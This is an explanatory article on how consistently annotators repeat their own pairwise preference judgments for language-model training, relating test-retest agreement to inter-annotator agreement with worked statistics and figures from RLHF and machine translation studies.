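# How often annotators reverse their own preference labels for language models

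## What a preference label is and what a repeated judgment measures

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers because nobody can write a test for the right answer to many chatbot requests, such as those for a poem, an explanation, or advice. Most readers can still say which of two responses they like more. The companies then use the labels to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

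In nearly all of this data, an annotator judges each pair only once, so we can't tell whether they would make the same choice a week later. Knowing this would help us judge how reliable a single label is and interpret the disagreement between annotators, who pick the same response on only about 60 to 75% of pairs in public datasets. Some of that disagreement may come from people wanting different things, and some from people whose own choices would change if they judged the pair again. Separating the two requires repeated judgments and some simple arithmetic.

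### From a choice to a reward model

Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Two chatbots were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, and the other wrote a looser poem with a line about three seconds of memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and an annotator picks one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response won.

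The modern form of the method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds over an average choice. A neural network learned to give each clip a score that accounted for the choices, and a second network learned to behave in ways that scored well. With language models the scoring network is the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces one number, r, for a prompt and a response. For each label, training reduces the quantity

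−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is small when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one and large when the rejected one scores higher. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

Repeated judgments are rare in this pipeline. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the usual data as so sparse that any two responses are compared only once. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from a dataset with four labels per comparison and kept one at random to imitate typical RLHF data. The most likely reason is cost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost less, between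 $0.10 and $0.70 a pair, and each judgment took from ten seconds to five minutes. At either price, labeling an old pair again costs about as much as labeling a new one, and the new pair gives the reward model training data on a prompt it has not seen.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that teams often use agreement between annotators as their main signal of quality. Annotators' agreement with themselves gets far less attention. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those concerned machine translation.

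### Where the Bradley–Terry model puts the randomness

The loss above comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

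The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify where the chance comes from, but the source determines whether an annotator would ever reverse a repeated judgment. Sun and colleagues give one derivation in which annotators choose deterministically. Each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always picks the response with the larger total. The only chance is in which annotator is drawn from the population. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the formula holds even though no annotator ever reverses a choice.

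The same formula also follows from randomness within each person. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has their own utility for each response, and random noise alters both utilities before the comparison. If the noise is redrawn each time, the annotator will sometimes choose differently the second time. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also interprets the model this way, and adds that annotators should be least consistent when the two responses have similar rewards. With one judgment per person per pair, the two accounts can produce the same data, so distinguishing them requires asking the same person about the same pair again.

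Only the ratio of the score gap to the noise can be estimated from repeated choices, not the size of either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the gap by a noise scale that varies from prompt to prompt, and doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. An annotator who picks A eight times in ten may also be judging a close pair carefully or a clear pair carelessly.

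### Ways to count agreement

The standard measurement term for asking again is the test-retest method. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes it as resubmitting some items to the same annotators after a lapse of time, and notes that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff called the property it measures stability. For preference labels, the two basic measures are the *flip rate*, the share of repeated pairs on which the annotator picks the other response the second time, and *retest agreement*, the share on which the annotator picks the same one. If there are no ties, these two shares add up to one. *Inter-annotator agreement* is the share of pairs on which two different annotators pick the same response.

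The arithmetic needs one more quantity. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator a personal probability of preferring one response of a given pair to the other. Call it p, the chance that this annotator picks A on any one occasion. An annotator with a completely fixed judgment has a p of 0 or 1. If the two occasions are independent and p stays put, a flip can happen in two ways:

- A first and then B, with probability p(1 − p);
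- B first and then A, with probability (1 − p)p.

The flip rate is therefore 2p(1 − p), and retest agreement, R, is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2R − 1))/2

for the response the annotator favours. With R at 68%, 2R − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p is 0.8. So an annotator who leans four to one towards a response will still reverse the choice about a third of the time.

Percentages of this kind look better than they are, since two coin tosses agree half the time. Kappa, a score due to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that. In the form that *Aligned Machine* (2026) uses,

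κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each label occurs. For retest data the two occasions take the place of two annotators. If A and B each win half the time, P_e is 0.5 and a retest agreement of 68% becomes a kappa of 0.36. Lopsided labels change this a good deal. Suppose a researcher records choices as left or right, and annotators choose the left-hand response 80% of the time on both occasions. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 68% is worth a kappa of zero.

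The table gives the conversions for a single value of p and the Bradley–Terry gap that would produce that value. The kappa column uses a chance agreement of one half.

| p | Score gap | Flip rate | Retest agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 48% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 42% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 32% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 18% | 82% | 0.64 |
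| 0.95 | 2.94 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Studies with many repeats often report a measure other than the flip rate between two occasions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), for example, asked people the same moral questions in ten sessions and measured how often they gave different responses. A common summary of such data is the *modal share*, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer. Readers can easily mistake this for retest agreement. An annotator with a p of 0.8 has a long-run modal share of 80% and so departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but the flip rate between any two occasions is 32%, because the less common answer can come on either one.

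For a single question, substituting the modal share m for p in the formula already given yields a flip rate of 2m(1 − m). If m is instead an average over many questions, the flip rate can lie anywhere between 1 − m and 2m(1 − m). For example, an average modal share of 80% corresponds to a flip rate of 32% if every question has a modal share of 80%, but 20% if the annotator always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and answers the rest at random. A small number of repeats also inflates the modal share. Someone who answers the same question at random ten times will, on average, give their most frequent answer 62% of the time, because ten random answers seldom split five and five.

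### Why an annotator might reverse a choice

The most mundane explanation is *response error*, in which the annotator holds a preference but chooses against it through a slip, haste or misreading. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the gap between the clips is extreme. Under that assumption, p is at most 0.95 and the flip rate is at least 9.5%, however obvious the better clip is.

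*Near-indifference* is the case that the Bradley–Terry formula can describe on its own. The two responses seem almost equally good, so small influences decide the choice. The annotator has not made a mistake and may have little preference either way. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that trains agents on the choices of simulated annotators, models this separately from error. One setting controls how sharply choices follow the difference in reward, and another reverses the answer with a fixed probability.

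In *preference change*, p itself moves between the two occasions. For example, the annotator may have come to care more about accuracy and less about tone. Lambert suggests that labeling many examples in a row may itself shift an annotator's preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that alignment should take account of "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning and ignore those due to inattention or cognitive bias, which assumes that someone can tell them apart. Preference change can also push the expected flip rate above 50%, which noise around a fixed p cannot do. An annotator whose p falls from 0.9 to 0.3 will flip 66% of the time.

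Below that ceiling, different explanations can produce the same flip rate. A flip rate of 32% over a large set of pairs could come from an annotator who has a firm preference on every pair and errs one time in five. It could also come from one who never errs, is certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%, or from one who was sure both times and changed their mind on 32% of the pairs. A single repeat is not enough to tell these cases apart, and the formula's value of p = 0.8 is correct only in the first case.

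### What the gap between the two kinds of agreement measures

Retest agreement is more useful when compared with inter-annotator agreement on the same pairs. For a given pair, each annotator in a population has their own p, and μ is the average of p across them.

An annotator who judges the pair twice picks A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)². Retest agreement for the pair is therefore the average of p² + (1 − p)² across annotators. For two different annotators, drawn independently, the chance that both pick A is μ², and the chance that both pick B is (1 − μ)². Subtract the second kind of agreement from the first and group the terms:

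retest − inter-annotator = [average of p² − μ²] + [average of (1 − p)² − (1 − μ)²].

The first bracket is the variance of p across annotators. The second is the variance of 1 − p, which is the same number. Hence

retest agreement − inter-annotator agreement = 2 × Var(p).

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove an equivalent result. They code the two choices as +1 and −1, which makes the variance four times as large, so the gap is half the variance.

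Suppose, with invented numbers, that retest agreement is 80% and inter-annotator agreement is 65%. The gap is 0.15, so the variance of p is 0.075 and its standard deviation is about 0.27, which means people's leanings on the pair differ a good deal. Two different people disagree 35% of the time. Comparing each annotator only with themselves would still give 20 of those 35 points, and the other 15 come from lasting differences between people. If both figures were 65%, the variance would be zero. Annotators would then differ no more from each other than from themselves, and all the apparent disagreement would be variation within people. If annotators never wavered, as in the derivation that Sun and colleagues set out, retest agreement would be 100% and all the disagreement would be between people.

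Saravanan and colleagues point out that a 50–50 vote is compatible with a population in which everyone chooses at random, one in which two camps hold opposite and perfectly stable views, and one in which nobody has a preference but the interface requires a choice. Inter-annotator agreement is 50% in all three cases, while retest agreement is 100% for the two camps and 50% for the others. A developer might reasonably average away the noise in a random population, but averaging the two camps produces a response policy that half of the annotators reject.

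The gap shows that annotators differ in lasting ways, but not why. The same paper stresses that a stable difference may reflect values, or may only mean that two annotators read the instructions differently and stuck to their readings. High retest agreement also doesn't prove good judgment. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it is correct. An annotator who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly reliable, even when the longer answer is worse.

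Abercrombie and colleagues ran one of the few studies that report both retest and inter-annotator agreement on the same items. They had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks and label them again after two weeks. The items were single texts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the agreement levels do not carry over to preference pairs. When annotators chose between two labels for whether a text was offensive, retest agreement was 74.4% and inter-annotator agreement was 68.3%. Under the identity, that gap corresponds to a variance of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The annotators disagreed with each other about 32% of the time and with their own earlier labels about 26% of the time, so their own inconsistency was large enough to match most of the disagreement between them.

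The authors also tried to infer causes from the two figures, without success. They had hoped to treat low agreement between people with high stability as a sign of subjectivity, and low values of both as a sign of ambiguity or poor work. But when researchers with a background in language processing sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories were not significantly related to the agreement scores. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the problem may be the categories as much as the scores.

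### When the arithmetic holds

The identity holds only if an annotator's repeated judgments are independent, and memory is the obvious threat to that. Suppose that all annotators share the same p, and that retest agreement and agreement between annotators should both be 65%. If annotators recognise 30% of the repeated pairs and give their old answer, measured retest agreement rises to 75.5%. The gap of 10.5 points then implies that p varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.23, when the true value is zero. Most of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found either repeated items within the same session or did not give enough information to determine the interval.

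Waiting longer weakens annotators' memory of their first labels but gives their preferences time to change, which lowers retest agreement and narrows the gap between it and between-person agreement. If between-person agreement also compares one annotator's first label with another's second, the gap equals twice the covariance, across annotators, between p on the first occasion and p on the second, even if preferences change. The gap therefore reflects only the differences between annotators that lasted from the first occasion to the second.

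Ties complicate these measures, and they are common. In the data behind *ResponseRank*, 26% of annotations were ties. Where the interface allows ties, an annotator can move from A to a tie, which is neither a repeat nor a reversal, so the flip rate no longer equals one minus retest agreement. Dropping every pair that received a tie leaves the easier pairs and will tend to raise both figures. If the interface forbids ties, an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a response, and the result looks like random choice. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, repeats measure lasting differences between people and an option to abstain measures missing preferences, and neither can replace the other.

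Retest agreement and inter-annotator agreement must be measured on the same pairs, with annotators drawn from the same population. The identity holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over a set of pairs, with the average variance on the right-hand side. It fails if a team has only its contested pairs relabeled and compares the result with inter-annotator agreement over the whole dataset. Retest agreement may then be lower than inter-annotator agreement. A variance cannot be negative, so a clearly negative gap (retest minus inter-annotator agreement) suggests mismatched pairs, a shift in p between the occasions, or a sample too small for the comparison.

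## Agreement between different annotators in public preference datasets

The range of 60 to 75% loosely summarizes agreement rates that separate teams have published since 2020, for different tasks and under different rules about ties. Some of these rates compare annotators with the researchers who hired them rather than with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, the range corresponds to kappas of about 0.2 to 0.5.

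### The papers behind the range

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labelers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Most comparisons had a single labeler, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could measure agreement. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On pairs of summaries from one small model, where the researchers had done most of their own labeling, labelers matched researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (±4). The labeler-researcher figure excludes every pair on which either person was indifferent, which removes some of the hardest pairs and probably raises the figure.

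These rates come without pair counts, but their margins of error allow a rough estimate. If the margins are standard errors, the number of independent comparisons is a(1 − a)/SE², where a is the agreement rate. That gives about 440 comparisons for the 77% rate and 120 for the 73% rate. The true counts were probably higher, because comparisons that share a labeler or a post carry less information than independent ones.

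Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank sets of four to nine responses to a prompt, and turned each ranking into pairs. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). Another group, whose labels the team kept out of training, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). If these margins are binomial standard errors, they suggest roughly 900 and 1,000 comparisons. The interface encouraged ties, which the team dropped before training the reward model, but the paper doesn't explain how ties count in the agreement rates. The team had screened only the training labelers, partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, yet they agreed with each other less than the unscreened group did. This is weak evidence about screening, because the two groups may have judged different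 pairs.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, the lowest of the well-known early figures. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The agreement was measured on about 320 test examples, giving a standard error of 2.7 points. The researchers called it poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on these examples than on the full test set. The interface had no tie option, and the dataset leaves out every comparison on which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference.

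Later papers often omit these details. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists the 63% as "single-rater pairwise agreement", next to 73–77% for summarization. The summarization range most likely combines the researcher–researcher and labeler–researcher figures. If so, none of these numbers measures agreement between two hired annotators.

Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) estimated that its authors and labelers agreed 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summarization. These rates are low partly because people chose among four options, where guessing gives 25%. The chance-corrected scores are about 0.25 and 0.17, which would correspond to 63% and 59% agreement with two options.

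### Newer datasets

Later figures mostly fall in the same range. *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, has four annotators for every pair. Their average agreement is 67.0%, using a leave-one-out method that compares one annotator with the other three. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement when students judged which response was more helpful and 86% when they judged which was less harmful.

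In the most thorough recent measurement, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI agents. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair independently. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). The experts had to select the report they preferred, and the kappa value is consistent with a choice between two options with no ties. The comparisons were hard by design because the team had kept only the two best reports for each question.

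*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately people predicted someone else's preferences, which is different from how often annotators' own preferences agree. Eleven participants held emotional conversations with chatbots and chose the responses they preferred. Three other people then tried to predict those choices in seven of the conversations. Their accuracy ranged from 50.0%, which is no better than chance, to 72.2%.

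| Source | People compared | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with labelers | Better summary | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | Better summary, one model | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | Better response | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labelers with each other | Better response | 77.3% |
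| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | More helpful or more harmful response | 63% |
| *HREF* | One annotator with three others | Better response | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Students with students | More helpful response | 70% |
| *RMB* | Students with students | Less harmful response | 86% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts with experts | Better research report | 71.4% |

### What makes people disagree

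Agreement depends most clearly on how much the two responses differ. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 85% when their most proficient labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one. It fell to about 65% when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. Labelers who were nearly indifferent between similar summaries would produce such a drop, though the two figures differ in both the difficulty of the pairs and the skill of the labelers. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest.

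When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from problems that discussion could fix, such as a missed detail or a different reading of the instructions. Some of the increase may also be due to deference, since people who discuss a case tend to settle on one answer.

Annotators also disagree more when they have to combine several criteria. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and found agreement of 69.0% and 66.5%. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference on responses from the same collection round, agreement was 61.7%. This may be because people who agree on which response is safer and which is more helpful can still weigh the two criteria differently. Agreement on a single criterion also varies between datasets.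 The 86% for harmlessness in *RMB* is about 20 points above the safety figure in *Safe RLHF*, though the prompts differed. The students in *RMB* also chose the five most important items from a list of key features for each prompt before deciding, which may have led them to consider the same things.

Subject matter has a moderate effect on agreement. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Across the eleven task categories in *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%.

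Agreement also depends on how responses are presented. Broukhim and colleagues gave one group written responses and another group the same responses as audio. The two groups rated the same response higher for only 53 of 100 prompts, close to chance. Many of the pairs were near-ties, and the groups agreed more often when the gap in ratings was larger. Both groups also favored longer responses and whichever response came second. If different annotators see the same pair in different orders, a preference for the second response will look like disagreement between them.

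None of these results shows whether the differences between annotators persist over time. An annotator might weigh safety heavily every time, or only on days when a recent prompt has brought it to mind. Order effects could make one annotator reverse a choice as easily as they could make two annotators disagree.

### Why averaging doesn't make anyone more consistent

In the text and audio experiment, average ratings from a group were much more reliable than ratings from one person. The 94 participants rated responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. Broukhim and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or from chance. For one rater, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.74 for text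 and 0.81 for audio, which Broukhim and colleagues describe as near good and good. The difference between text and audio was not statistically significant.

The higher pair of figures follows from the lower one. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.241 and 8.9 raters per response, the formula gives 0.74 for the average rating, matching the reported value for text. Each rating combines the response's general standing with the rater's personal deviation from it. Averaging k raters divides the variance of the deviations by k but doesn't change the variance between responses or any individual's deviation. The deviations include both lasting differences in taste and passing whims, and averaging reduces the effect of both, so a high score for the average can't show how often raters would repeat their own ratings.

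Majority votes on pairs can also be much more consistent than individual annotators. Suppose every annotator independently picks response A with probability 0.8 each time they label a pair. A majority of nine will pick A 98% of the time, and two separate panels of nine will agree 96% of the time, even though each annotator would reverse their own label 32% of the time if asked twice. Stiennon and colleagues saw a smaller gain when they took the most common label from three labelers, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

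Averaging helps only when a majority of the population prefers one response, in which case a larger panel identifies that preference with more confidence. If the population splits evenly, whether from indifference or because two camps disagree, a larger panel is no more informative. The reliability of 0.74 covers responses to many different prompts, some of which draw better responses than others, so it doesn't measure the reliability of a choice between two responses to the same prompt.

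### Whether agreement caps a reward model's accuracy

People often treat inter-annotator agreement as a ceiling on how well a reward model can predict preferences. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between their experts "a practical upper bound" for models trained on these labels. Their model matched 65.7% of held-out preferences, and they conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits.

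A model can always predict the more common choice, but the argument treats it as one more annotator whose choices vary like everyone else's. Suppose all annotators share the same p on every pair. Two annotators then agree as often as one annotator would on a retest, so by the earlier formula, agreement of 71.4% implies a p of about 0.83. A model that always predicts the more common choice will therefore match a single annotator about 83% of the time. Two annotators agree less often because either of them can depart from the more common choice, while the model never does.

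On real data the split varies from pair to pair. Let μ again be the average of p across annotators, and let c = |2μ − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. For any one pair,

agreement between two annotators = (1 + c²)/2,

best possible match with one annotator = (1 + c)/2.

Since c lies between 0 and 1, c² is never larger than c. For every pair, the best possible match (the ceiling) is therefore at least as high as inter-annotator agreement, so the same holds on average. The two averages are equal only when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. The average ceiling is highest when every pair has the same split. For average agreement of 71.4%, it lies between 71.4% and 83%. At the lower end, annotators are unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the other 57%.

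Three votes per pair don't narrow the range, because with two options, the share of pairs on which all three annotators agree depends on the same quantity as pairwise agreement, the average of c². Four or more votes would begin to show whether the data mix clear pairs with coin tosses or have moderate majorities throughout.

The labels in this dataset are also majority votes of three, which are less noisy than single labels. If every pair splits 83 to 17, the majority of three matches the more common choice 92% of the time, so the best possible score is 92%. In the coin-toss case it is still 71.4%. The model's 65.7% is between 6 and 26 points below the best possible score. The paper's conclusion would be reasonable if the gap is near 6 points, but if it is near 26, most of the removable error would come from the model.

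Differences between annotators don't change the calculation for a model that gives everyone the same answer, because its accuracy depends only on the average μ. They can greatly affect the accuracy available to a model that is given the annotator's identity. Suppose that on every pair 83% of annotators always choose one response and 17% always choose the other. Agreement is again about 71.4% and a general model can reach 83%, but a model that has learned each annotator's preferences could reach 100%. If all annotators instead share a p of 0.83, knowing their identities adds nothing. Inter-annotator agreement is the same in both cases, but retest agreement would be higher in the first.

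In data from Stiennon and colleagues, a panel of other labelers matched a labeler's choices more often than another single labeler did, so the agreement rate between two labelers is not a ceiling on how well those choices can be predicted. On summaries from their smaller supervised model, the panel matched the labeler 74.4% of the time (±2.0), compared with 68.6% (±1.7) for a single labeler. The panel also did better on the three other sets of summaries, though with larger margins of error. Their largest reward model in these tests matched labelers about as often as a single labeler did, slightly more on two of the four sets and slightly less on the other two, all within the margin of error.

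Bai and colleagues similarly found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many noisy labels averages them much as a panel does, so a model can end up closer to the common judgment than the people who labeled its data.

Noise in the test labels limits measured accuracy, and a model that scores near the agreement rate is doing about as well as a typical annotator. Ouyang and colleagues report reward-model accuracy of 72.4% on labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on held-out labelers. The first figure is almost identical to their 72.6% agreement rate, but the model may still have had room to improve, because with a shared p, agreement of 72.6% would put the ceiling on measured accuracy at about 84%.

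### No retest figures alongside

The papers report these agreement rates but not how often annotators gave the same label when shown the same comparison again. Stiennon and colleagues came closest to checking whether labelers changed over time. They worried that labelers' criteria might drift, so in most batches they included comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The proportion of comparisons in which labelers preferred each kind stayed roughly constant.

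Comparing labelers' overall preference rates over time can detect a shift in the whole group but not reversals by individuals. Suppose labelers prefer the model's summary 40% of the time in March and again in June. They may have made the same choices both times, or many may have reversed theirs in opposite directions, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

Inter-annotator agreement still limits how high the flip rate can be. By the variance identity, retest agreement on the same pairs can't be lower than agreement between annotators, provided that each person's p stays fixed and the two judgments are independent. For the experts who compared research reports, the flip rate would then be at most 28.6%, and it could be zero if all their disagreement came from firm and lasting differences. As agreement rises from 60% to 75%, the maximum flip rate falls from 40% to 25%. The 63% from Bai and colleagues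 doesn't set a limit for the crowdworkers alone, because it measures their agreement with a different population.

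## Machine translation rankings: self-agreement and agreement with others measured side by side

Machine translation researchers had judges repeat comparisons years before companies collected chatbot preferences at scale. They did this for the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual competition in which research groups submit systems that translate the same news articles and people judge the results. The organizers wanted to know whether those judgments were reliable enough to decide the competition. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2007), Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues measured judges' agreement with each other and with themselves for three types of judgment, and later organizers continued the practice.

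### Five translations, ten pairs

A judge saw a source sentence with the outputs of up to five systems and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organizers then split each ranking of five into ten pairs. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a judge whose ranks of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 produce ten wins and losses. Ranks of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 1 produce only seven, because the other three pairs are ties. Two judgments of a pair counted as agreeing if both put A ahead, both put B ahead, or both called it a tie.

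Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had each judge evaluate 10% of the items twice and drew 40% from a pool that all judges shared. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), in *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, gave each judge a batch of 20 screens with three sentences to rank on each. Nine screens used sentences from a pool of only 60, so that different judges would often see the same ones, and nine drew on a pool of 1,000. The other two repeated screens from the batch, with the same systems' translations.

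### How far self-agreement exceeded agreement with others

The table covers the ranking of whole sentences. In 2010 and 2011 the organizers mixed human translations with the machine outputs. Judges usually ranked the human version first, which raised both kinds of agreement, so the rows for those years leave out every comparison with a human translation. The 2011 row covers individual systems for European languages. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) gives the kappas for that row and recalculated kappas for 2010. The 2012 row comes from *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012).

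| Year | Agreement with other judges | Self-agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa, other judges | Kappa, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 57.8% | 69.1% | 33.3% (assumed) | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 2009 | 54.9% | 70.7% | 33.3% (assumed) | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2010 | 62.6% | 73.4% | 36.7% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 2011 | 56.1% | 68.5% | 35.5% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 2012 | 56.8% | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Self-agreement was 10 to 16 points higher than agreement with others. Judges still changed their answer on 27 to 33% of repeated pairs, while two different judges gave different answers on 37 to 45%. In each year, judges disagreed with themselves between two-thirds and three-quarters as often as they disagreed with each other.

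The variance identity also holds for three answers, where the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is the sum of the variances, across judges, in the probabilities of choosing A, choosing B and calling a tie. The gaps in the table therefore indicate real differences between judges, though only approximately, because the organizers measured the two kinds of agreement on overlapping but not identical sets of pairs.

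*Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports only kappas, which averaged 0.37 between different judges and 0.52 between a judge's own repeated judgments. These averages are close to those from the earlier years.

Judges were more consistent on simpler questions. In 2008 they also ranked translations of short phrases, giving the same answer on 82.5% of repeated comparisons and agreeing with each other on 67.1%. When they only had to say whether a phrase was acceptable, self-agreement was 92.8% and agreement with others was 82.1%. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of phrases. The organizers used only phrases that their software could match to text in every system's translation, which may have favored easy ones.

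### Differences between languages and judges

The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others varied far more between language pairs than between years. In 2011 judges of French-to-English translations repeated 81.6% of their own answers and agreed with each other on 58.4%. For English to Spanish the figures were 60.1% and 54.8%. In 2012 judges of English-to-Czech translations agreed with themselves slightly less often than with other judges, 56.6% against 57.6%. Self-agreement was also slightly lower for German to English in 2014, with a kappa of 0.34 against 0.37.

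Much of this variation is probably noise. English to Czech had a gap of 15 points in 2011 and −1 in 2012, a change that nothing about the languages would explain. The samples were also small. If a tenth of the French-to-English screens in 2011 were repeats, about 24 screens would have yielded some 700 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, because moving one translation from first place to last reverses four of the ranking's ten pairs. When Bojar and colleagues recalculated the 2012 results with new software, the self-agreement kappa for Spanish to English rose from 0.65 to a perfect 1, which they attributed to having very little data.

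In 2011 the Spanish-to-English contest included two very weak systems, which made many comparisons easy, while the German-to-English systems were closely matched. Judges agreed with each other on 68.3% of the Spanish comparisons and 53.6% of the German ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues plausibly concluded that low agreement was a sign of close competition. Self-agreement fell much less, from 71.9% for Spanish to 67.0% for German. If judges had been choosing at random between similar translations, their self-agreement should have fallen to about the same level as their agreement with each other. Perhaps judges decided the close cases by settled priorities, such as grammar over completeness, that differed from one judge to another. They may also have remembered their first answers.

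In the 2013 evaluation, researchers from the competing teams supplied about 280,000 pairwise rankings, and paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied 664,000. Averaged over ten language pairs, the researchers' agreement (kappa) was 0.40 with each other and 0.56 with themselves, while the crowdworkers' was 0.26 and 0.47.

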